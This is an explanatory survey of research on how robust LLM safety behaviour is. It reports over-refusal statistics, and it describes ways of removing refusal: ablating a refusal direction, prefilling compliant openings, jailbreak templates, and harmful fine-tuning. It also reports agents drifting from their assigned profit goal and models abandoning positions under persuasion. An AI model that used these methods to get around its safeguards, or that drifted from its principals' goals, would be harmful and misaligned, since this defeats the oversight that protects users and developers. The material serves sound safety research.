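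Recent commercial models do much better on general requests. In Anthropic's tests with harmless requests on sensitive topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 0.13 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 0.23 percent, according to the LessWrong post *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, also describes over-refusal as rare, but the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic uses its own tests, so these rates are not comparable with those from OR-Bench.

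Rates can be far higher in specialist subjects. In May 2026 Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. Each task came in three versions, in which the target protein was harmless, borderline or from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Depending on the model, the refusal rate was anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 95 percent. To see whether refusals tracked the risk, they calculated

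*J* = (refusal rate for dangerous targets) − (refusal rate for harmless targets)

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous targets. (Even the dangerous versions describe legitimate research, so a high score shows that refusals follow the risk, not that they are correct.)

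Some of these refusals probably came from separate filters rather than the model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which suggests a fixed template. Filters also caused much of the over-refusal in Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model's safeguards passed about 8 percent of the tasks in one general test suite to another model, and a second tester reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent. A developer can loosen a filter without retraining the model, so these figures are weak evidence about how firmly post-training has fixed refusal.

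Wording can matter as much as the subject. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of the prompts, using four other system prompts. The results varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A fixed filter would explain Claude's stability. The other three do badly on the rewording test, although a different description of the assistant's role might reasonably change some answers.

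### The first few tokens of an answer

Even when a model refuses reliably, the refusal may depend on how its answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2. They measured how much post-training had changed the models' predictions at each token of harmful answers. The change was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They also found that base models usually went on to refuse when given the opening words of a refusal.

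"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes "shallow safety alignment", in which a post-trained model can apparently be safe largely because it starts with something like "I can't help with that", after which even a base model would complete the refusal. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a few assistant-style words can narrow the range of what a base model writes next.

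If refusal depends mostly on how a response opens, a model that has begun to comply should often continue. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested this by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and letting five open models continue. The models gave harmful answers 49.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 percent when they wrote their own openings. People who run an open model can use this method, but most chatbot users can't because they don't control the model's output.

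Different training can reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Training with a staged curriculum produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Standard DPO had some effect beyond the opening, with average suppression of 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100, but the curriculum raised this to 9.0. It also made the models more resistant to supplied openings. Shallowness therefore seems to result from the usual training methods and not from a fixed limit.

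### One direction or several

Refusal can also be thin inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied chat models' activations with a calculation much like the one behind the Assistant Axis:

*r* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. Removing the part of the activations that lay along *r* stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. Together, these effects are much better evidence than a correlation would be that the direction helps cause refusal. When Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four open models, harmful answers rose from 1–2.5 percent to 60–92 percent.

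Later research found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals based on safety policy and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each type had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. To explain this, the paper proposes that all the types share a core set of internal features, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

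Having several refusal directions makes refusal more robust only if an attack can disable one without disabling the others. Suppose a model has three independent mechanisms, each able to produce a refusal, and an attack has a 20 percent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all three is 0.8 percent (0.2³). If all three depend on a shared feature that the attack has a 20 percent chance of disabling, the chance of disabling all three is 20 percent, the same as with one mechanism.

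Current models seem closer to the second case. Coalson and Hong tried six jailbreaks that work in quite different ways, and all of them weakened the refusal direction, by as much as 83 percent. They also tested causation on a Gemma model, where one of these attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time and suppressed the refusal direction by 96 percent. Restoring the direction stopped the attack entirely, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left its success rate at 80 percent.

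### Training for redundant refusal

A safety device is fail-open if it lets things through when it breaks, and fail-closed if it blocks them. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because a model that loses one important feature complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Attackers can exploit this single point of failure in many ways, so defending against each jailbreak separately would not remove it.

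Their remedy trains a model in ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They then block that direction along with those from all earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts without them. To limit over-refusal, they also train on 4,700 harmless prompts, 200 of them from XSTest. The quantity they minimize is

−log *p*(refusal, with the directions blocked) + *λ* × (distance from the original model on harmless prompts)

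The distance is again a KL divergence. The weight *λ* controls how much the training protects ordinary helpfulness. In a small Gemma model, raising *λ* from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8 to 94.5 percent, while the jailbreak success rate rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

The main experiment used *λ* = 1 and tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against the six jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded about 28 percent of the time before the training and 1.6 percent after it. The best rival method, which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its activations, reduced the rate to 2.1 percent, and chance could explain the difference. The advantage was clearer on harmless prompts, where compliance averaged 88.5 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for the rival.

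The 88.5 percent figure covers both everyday requests and the alarming-looking ones from XSTest. On XSTest alone, redundant refusal lowered the average compliance rate from 92 percent in the original models to 80 percent. The models therefore refused more harmless requests on average, although the one Qwen model refused slightly fewer.

The internal tests support the claim of redundancy. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. In a variant that blocked only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it to 97 percent. The redundancy is incomplete, though, because removing a newly calculated direction still produced harmful answers 17 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent in the original model.

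Results for the same Llama model show that redundancy and depth are different properties. The six jailbreaks succeeded against it an average of 0.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any of the models, but it gave harmful answers 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time when Coalson and Hong supplied the opening of its answer. Across the five models, the average rate of harmful answers with supplied openings fell from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. Qi and colleagues had already suggested that safety might have more than one kind of depth.

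Attackers can also succeed by trying many times. With up to 7,200 random variations on each request, attacks succeeded on 14 percent of requests to the retrained Llama 2 model and 12 percent of those to a retrained Gemma model, compared with 98 and 82 percent for the original models. The study did not test reasoning models, which may implement refusal differently.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that existing methods of this kind simulate failures that mostly produce one type of harmful reply, whereas real jailbreaks produce many. Their method searches for several changes to the activations that have different effects, then trains the model to refuse under all of them. They report that this improves resistance to jailbreaks in three small open models. In the canalization analogy, this is selection for stability against a wider range of disturbances.

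### Refusal rate and reachability

A refusal rate counts only the answers that a tester sees. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, instead estimate how much probability a model gives to harmful answers, including those it does not happen to write. For a prompt *x*, they define harmful reachability as

*H*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*), summed over every harmful continuation *y*

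There are far too many continuations to check, so the researchers follow at most the two most probable tokens at each step for eight steps, which gives no more than 256 continuations (2⁸). A judge model labels each one harmful or safe. The calculation ignores the discarded branches, so if the labels are right, it can only underestimate the total.

They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then with a fixed set of 18 jailbreak templates.

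| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | Requests where any template worked | Highest reachability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

All four models look perfectly safe on plain requests when the software always picks the most probable token. But Mistral's reachability was about 100 times Llama's (0.211 versus 0.002). If every request had a 0.211 chance of a harmful answer, a tester who sampled ten answers to one request would see at least one harmful answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent if the chance were 0.002. Sampling more answers would therefore have revealed much of what the refusal rate missed here.

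The jailbreak templates changed the ranking. The Qwen models were nearly as safe as Llama on plain requests, but they had higher reachability than Mistral with the templates. Low reachability on plain requests therefore doesn't show that refusal will survive a jailbreak, because it describes the answers available from one prompt and a jailbreak changes that prompt.

As a check, the researchers sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73, so the measure is useful for deciding where to test further. However, eight tokens is only about six words, so the judge often has only a compliant opening from which to predict the rest of the answer. The measure may partly reflect the same dependence on openings that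 Qi and colleagues found.

### Too broad and too thin at once

It is unclear whether models that refuse too much are harder to misuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (*r* = −0.032). With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, and their two judge models often disagreed about which answers were harmful. In earlier tests with OR-Bench, safer models tended to over-refuse more.

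Frequent refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety on OR-Bench. The Airavata model refused 40.7 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts but still gave harmful replies to 11.7 percent of its toxic ones. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 0.8 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.16 percent of the toxic ones. But it is also one of the models that the 18 templates defeated on every request, so doing well on both measures doesn't rule out thin refusal.

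A model that relies on superficial cues can both refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Suppose it scores how alarming a request looks and refuses at 5 or above. A harmless question about killing a computer process scores 6, while a disguised harmful request scores 4. Lowering the threshold to 3 would block the disguised request but also more harmless ones, while raising it to 7 would allow the harmless question but also more harmful requests. Steering along a refusal direction seems to act like moving this threshold, which would explain why all 11 types of refusal showed the same trade-off. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

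A model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, so better recognition would not fix every failure. *Minionese* describes a study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions in model activations for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar partway through harmful answers. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, they could use the activations there to tell harmful content from harmless, and the difference became clearer as the answer grew longer. The activations for the answer's own words showed the difference much less clearly.

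Refusal can therefore be a wide but shallow valley on the landscape. The model refuses many requests, including some it should answer, but a small push in the right direction is enough to make it comply.

### Suppressed knowledge as hidden variation

Refusal training leaves much of a model's harmful knowledge in place. Removing one direction from the activations brings out harmful answers without teaching the model anything, much as a shortage of the protein Hsp90 reveals the effects of mutations that flies already carry. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal, but it changes the weights, so harmful answers after fine-tuning are weaker evidence of what the model had already learned.

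Trained refusal only partly resembles canalization. Hidden mutations normally have little visible effect, whereas a model openly uses much of its suppressed knowledge for other purposes. For example, a model that refuses to write malware may still explain how to secure a network. Refusal mostly hides a way of using the knowledge. It also blocks certain requests rather than buffering everything the model does against small deviations.

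The most useful difference for safety is that a model's hidden behaviour is easier to anticipate. Nobody could have predicted from a normal-looking fly which deformity its offspring would develop, but a model whose refusal fails will usually attempt what the user asked for. Developers can therefore test for dangerous abilities using versions that do not refuse. Anthropic, for example, tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. Such tests cover only the behaviour that someone thinks to request, so they could miss a harmful tendency that no test prompt brings out.

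## Why a growing context can change behaviour suddenly

Most of the jailbreaks in the last section use a single prompt, but a model can also leave its usual behaviour after many small influences, none of which would be enough alone. It can learn a pattern from examples in its context, which includes the conversation so far, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is normally useful because a user can show a model what to do instead of describing it. But enough examples can also bring back behaviour that post-training suppressed. Often the behaviour seems to barely change at first, and then changes over a fairly short stretch of text.

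### Adding up the evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for when the change happens. It treats a language model as if it held a belief about which of two characters is speaking, its usual one or a target persona. If *p* is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, the log-odds of its doing so are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, −4 to about 2 percent and 4 to about 98 percent.

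Log-odds are convenient because evidence adds to them. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it (the prior) plus a term for how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other. If every example fits the persona and all count equally, this term grows in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. But earlier studies had found that later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply *N* by a discount, *γN*^(−*α*), which gives *γN*^(1 − *α*). Their full equation is

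log-odds of the persona = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*) + *am*

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α*, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly further examples come to add less evidence. The last term is the effect of steering the activations towards the persona, where *m* is the size of the push and *a* converts it into log-odds. The formula treats this effect as a fixed addition whatever the context, so steering is equivalent to changing the prior.

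The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, at

*N*\* = [−(*b* + *am*)/*γ*]^(1/(1 − *α*))

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which it would answer "yes". The models were post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers measured the probability of the persona's answer with 0 to 128 examples in the context and at 29 steering strengths. They averaged the results over 100 random selections of examples, which gave 725 values for each model and persona, and fitted the formula's four parameters, *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*, to those values.

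They then hid the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden values. The average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For predictions of the crossover point *N*\*, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.97.

This is a close fit for four numbers, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict long contexts from short ones, because the fitted data covered every context length. Many of the values were also close to 100 percent, where most S-shaped curves would fit well. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which made the answers little better than chance however many examples there were.

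The formula also describes averages better than individual conversations. If each conversation changed at a different point, the average would rise more smoothly than any single conversation, so a good fit to the average is only weak evidence of how abruptly one conversation changes.

### An invented example

Suppose one model's prior log-odds for a persona are −8 and another's are −12. For both models, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples (*γ* = 1, *α* = 0.5). These numbers are made up.

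| Examples in context | Persona's answer, prior −8 | Persona's answer, prior −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 144 | 98% | 50% |
| 196 | 99.8% | 88% |

In the first model, the first 36 examples raise the probability by 12 percentage points and the next 64 raise it by 76, even though the first 36 raise the log-odds more (by 6, compared with 4). The change looks sudden only because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, the same one as in the earlier refusal example, is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It does not require an abrupt change inside the model at 64 examples.

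The stronger prior moves the midpoint from 64 examples to 144. It also makes the change more gradual, because each additional example has less effect by then. At the midpoint, one more example adds about 1.6 percentage points in the first model and 1.0 in the second. Going from 12 to 88 percent takes an additional 64 examples in the first model and 96 in the second.

Conversations grow one message at a time, so the slope per example is a better guide to how much warning a monitor would get than the slope on a logarithmic scale. Researchers often plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. On such a graph, the second model's curve looks steeper even though it rises more slowly per example, because going from 12 to 88 percent requires only twice as many examples in the second model, compared with 2.8 times as many in the first.

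In this model, then, a stronger prior delays the change without sharpening it. The danger is that tests which stop early will see nothing. A tester who sampled 50 answers with 16 examples in the context would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no persona-like answers from the first model and a 98 percent chance with the second. (A later section covers the limits of finite testing more generally.)

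A developer who can read the probabilities directly could do better. For the first model, the log-odds are −8, −6 and −4 at 0, 4 and 16 examples. Those three values determine *b*, *γ* and *α*, so the developer can predict the midpoint of 64 long before the behaviour becomes common. But the prediction is sensitive to errors in the measured log-odds. If the last value were measured as −4.3, the predicted midpoint would be about 91, and if it were −3.7, about 49.

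### Does post-training change only the prior?

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B using a similar formula, in which the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. Post-training had lowered the prior for harmful answers and for three unwanted personas, but these behaviours returned with enough examples. Arora and colleagues conclude that such training changes how likely a model is to start a behaviour but not how readily it learns the behaviour from context.

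If that is right, post-training canalizes behaviour only in a limited sense. The same few examples have less visible effect on the post-trained model, but each still shifts the log-odds by as much as before. In terms of Waddington's landscape, post-training starts the ball further from the ridge but does not make the valley walls steeper.

The evidence for this comes from only one pair of small models. The formula also fitted real models only moderately well. Across seven post-trained models, its typical error was about 16 percent of the average probability, and three formulas with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted about equally well. The separate estimates of prior and evidence therefore depend partly on which formula the researcher chose.

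Arora and colleagues ran further tests on tiny models that they trained on artificial data. Small amounts of SFT mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more of it. DPO changed more of what the models had learned, and every formula fitted worse as DPO continued. In models without post-training, they also predicted the rest of each curve from its first 5 percent. The Bayesian formula's error was about 5 percent of the average probability, compared with 6 to 11 percent for the others. This is encouraging for early warning, but they did not report the same test on real models.

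Sudden change also occurs without post-training. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B long lists of words that traced random paths through a hidden network. They fitted nearly the same S-shaped formula to the model's accuracy at naming a connected word. The model needed more context for a grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for a ring, which takes 64. So the earlier rule about comparing a chatbot with its base model also applies to sudden changes.

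### Belief, copying and other explanations

The formula could hold even if a model simply copies patterns from earlier in the text instead of reasoning about evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by transferring activations from a text based on one network to a text based on the other. The transfer raised the probability of connections that the second text had never shown, which copying from that text cannot explain. But the effect on those connections appeared only in later layers, and steering affected them less. They conclude that inference and copying probably both contribute.

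Other tests suggest that the Bayesian account is at best approximate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updates inside the models moved further from the ideal as a game went on. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated evidence better.

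*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters on predicting coin tosses. Someone who starts with no opinion about a coin should estimate a 50 percent chance of heads after seeing either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60 percent but the second only to about 51 percent. The current estimate therefore doesn't show how easily new evidence will change it.

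Li and colleagues gave each model the results of 64 tosses, then added new ones to see how many it took to outweigh the old. An ideal observer would treat the old results as worth 64 new tosses. The models treated them as worth 20–53 when they saw the full list and 9–151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, the range narrowed to 58–67.

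These results make it risky to treat *γ* as a fixed property of a model, because the form of the evidence can matter more than its amount. They also complicate the claim that steering is equivalent to changing the prior. Li and colleagues used steering to install a belief in two 8-billion-parameter models. Sixteen new tosses erased the belief, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. The tasks differ too much for this to refute Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which the effect of steering persists as examples accumulate.

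*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) proposes a rival formula for the threshold. It uses the model's internal representations to compare the conversation so far with possible good and bad continuations. A model can tip into bad output after a run of its own good output, without a series of bad examples. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, leaving out two near the boundary.

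Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, proposes a score that rises with support from the examples but is reduced by a penalty that grows with their number. A model follows the examples when their score exceeds that of its prior habit. This formula therefore predicts that too many examples can return a model to its old behaviour, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' formula more examples always make the persona more likely.

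Chang's main demonstration is harmless. After two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition, every frontier model tested answered "8 − 3" with 11. A person would probably do the same, so a sudden change can be what the user wants. When the examples fitted more than one rule, the models' answers differed. For "15 − 8", some gave 23 (the sum) and others gave 70 (ten times the difference).

### Larger models

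Most of the persona results come from small models answering yes or no. This format makes the probability easy to measure but leaves out most of what an assistant does. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task with three possible labels, where the correlation was 0.96, and personas with milder traits, such as an interest in science, where it was 0.87.

They tested one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the formula fitted it as well as the small ones. But the larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. Either a weaker prior or stronger evidence from each example could explain this. In the invented example, doubling the strength of the evidence would move the first model's midpoint from 64 to 16 and the second's from 144 to 36. A more capable model could therefore change sooner than a weaker one even if its post-training had given it a stronger prior.

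In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested larger commercial models. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. When another model tried to persuade them over two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation grew. The researchers had picked questions on which models often disagree. If the models' priors on these questions were close to even, the belief formula would predict early movement instead of a long delay.

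Some behaviour changes gradually over a long conversation for other reasons. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, adds to the fading of earlier instructions. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message, so accumulated context is not always what matters.

### Long agent tasks

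An agent's context fills with its own earlier actions, so a mistake can become an example for the next step. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions to maximize profit, while messages from others pressed it to favour the environment. The researchers measured drift as roughly the share of the budget invested in the wrong kind of stock. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, while newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, showed almost no drift.

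The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini partway through, with the record of its drift still in the context. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal. A developer who had run only the first test would have thought nearly all of these models equally stable.

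Another experiment changed the official goal after 15 steps. Over the next ten steps, agents almost always followed only the old goal or only the new one. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. Here the accumulated context made some agents too rigid instead of disrupting them.

We would expect this all-or-nothing pattern from a threshold, but the experiment doesn't locate one because it did not increase the context in small steps. The task also offered only two goals. In a separate goal-switching test, drift was generally greater after 32 steps than after 16. Some of this drift may have been poor execution, since agents often bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones. Most models recovered much better when the task was to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, so the results depend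 a good deal on the setting.

Text that supports no persona or goal can change behaviour too. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens or passages of fiction, to the tasks of four agents in *When Refusals Fail*. With random tokens, one model refused harmful tasks more often and another refused them less often. Both models also got worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The belief formula would predict no change, because random tokens are not evidence for either character. Length itself seems to have a separate effect, whose direction is hard to predict.

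*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that compacting a long context can silently delete safety instructions from the start of a task. A summary that keeps whatever seems relevant to the work may leave out a prohibition that has not come up yet. The agent's behaviour could then change abruptly just after its context gets shorter.

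## How trained behaviour holds up under further training

Role-play, jailbreaks and long conversations can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Further training changes the weights, so resistance to it belongs to the learning landscape. The retraining test, which checks for this resistance, matters in practice because companies often fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, and a model that passed its safety tests before fine-tuning may behave differently afterwards.

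### The safety basin

The simplest way to disturb a model's weights is to add random noise. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose a random direction *d* in the space of all possible weights, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the model along it:

new weights = *θ* + *αd*

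At each distance *α*, Peng and colleagues gave the shifted model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase. Up to a certain distance, the models refused about as reliably as before. Beyond it, refusals disappeared almost at once, although the models could still write fluently. They call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. Performance on subjects such as mathematics and history instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

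The sharp edge may come partly from how they measured safety. Their software always took the most probable token, so a model whose preference for refusing shrank steadily would keep refusing until the preference reached zero, and then stop. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that basins appear mainly in pass-or-fail tests, while measures based on probabilities change smoothly. They argue that thresholds don't fully explain the basins, because a model whose weights have been shifted within a basin often words its answers differently but still gets them right.

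To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average percentage of harmful requests that fail when the weights are randomly shifted by up to half their size. Llama 2 scored 85, and Vicuna, another chat model built from the Llama 2 base model, scored 73. The average excludes shifted models that comply with every harmful request, so the score reflects safety inside the basin more than the basin's width. If basins had perfectly sharp edges, a narrow one would score as high as a wide one.

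The basin also depends on the context. Without its system prompt, an early Mistral model's score fell from 74 to 21.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on harmful examples. Ten examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.2 to 85 percent for Llama 2 and from 2.5 to 89 percent for Vicuna. When they combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the rates stayed close to their original levels. They conclude that VISAGE can predict which models are more vulnerable to fine-tuning. But this comparison covers only two models, and ranking them by their original refusal rates would have given the same order.

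The proposed explanation for the failures is that fine-tuning moves a model out of its basin. This is true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model is safe. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning on ten examples can move a model out when so many random shifts do not.

### Why random shifts are a weak test

Much of the difference between the effects of random shifts and training comes from the number of weights in a model. In a space with *n* dimensions, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one averages about √(2/(π*n*)). For 7 billion weights, that is about 0.00001. If one particular direction leads to unsafe behaviour, a random shift moves the model along it by only about a hundred-thousandth of the shift's length. Training can move the model in that direction much more directly.

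Chen and colleagues established with 99 percent confidence that a small shift to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaves its safety score unchanged in more than 90 percent of random directions. But when they searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest shift they tried destroyed every ability they measured.

Real fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving the weights in the direction of an official update to the Qwen model had much the same effect as moving them in a random direction, while fine-tuning on general instructions produced a narrower basin. In the direction produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, but the model kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

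In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get an alignment direction. The chat model stays safe over a long distance along this direction, but soon becomes unsafe along the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes. They call this uneven shape a "narrow safety basin". They emphasize that the harmful directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction. However, nearly all directions in weight space are almost at right angles to it, so the angle alone can't explain the danger.

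One remedy is to penalize movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In tests where 0 to 20 percent of the training data was harmful, models trained with the penalty gave harmful answers 4 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent without it, and did about as well on the intended task. The penalty also keeps a model closer to its starting point, which could explain some of the benefit. But models trained with a method that limits drift more broadly gave harmful answers 14 percent of the time on average, so the choice of direction probably matters too.

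Random shifts are like mutations, while fine-tuning is more like selective breeding. A population that tolerates most mutations may still change quickly when a breeder selects for one trait. Tests with random shifts therefore make a model look more resistant to training than it is.

### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two chat models on 3,000 examples from an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They selected the examples by gradient size, which measures how much each example would change the weights.

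| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful requests that succeed | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to require very short answers, where a chat model would normally write more. Some of the damage may therefore come from learning a new format, which is plausible if refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, as earlier evidence suggests. Limiting the size of each update was not enough to prevent the damage, so the choice of examples matters as well.

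### Do models spring back towards the base model?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that further training lets a model return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, the first stage of training, which produces the base model. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

One argument is based on treating a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model assigns a token probability *p*, it can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Training minimizes this number of bits, so learning to predict a dataset is equivalent to learning to compress it. A model with limited capacity compresses several datasets best overall by favouring the largest.

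Language models are pre-trained on far more data than is used to align them. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that when a model is trained further on a small new dataset, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there were 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. On this account, pre-training canalizes behaviour more strongly than post-training does, and further training tends to move an aligned model back towards the base model's behaviour.

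The proof assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and recent examples can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. If dataset size alone determined the result, a relatively small set of examples could hardly turn a base model into an assistant.

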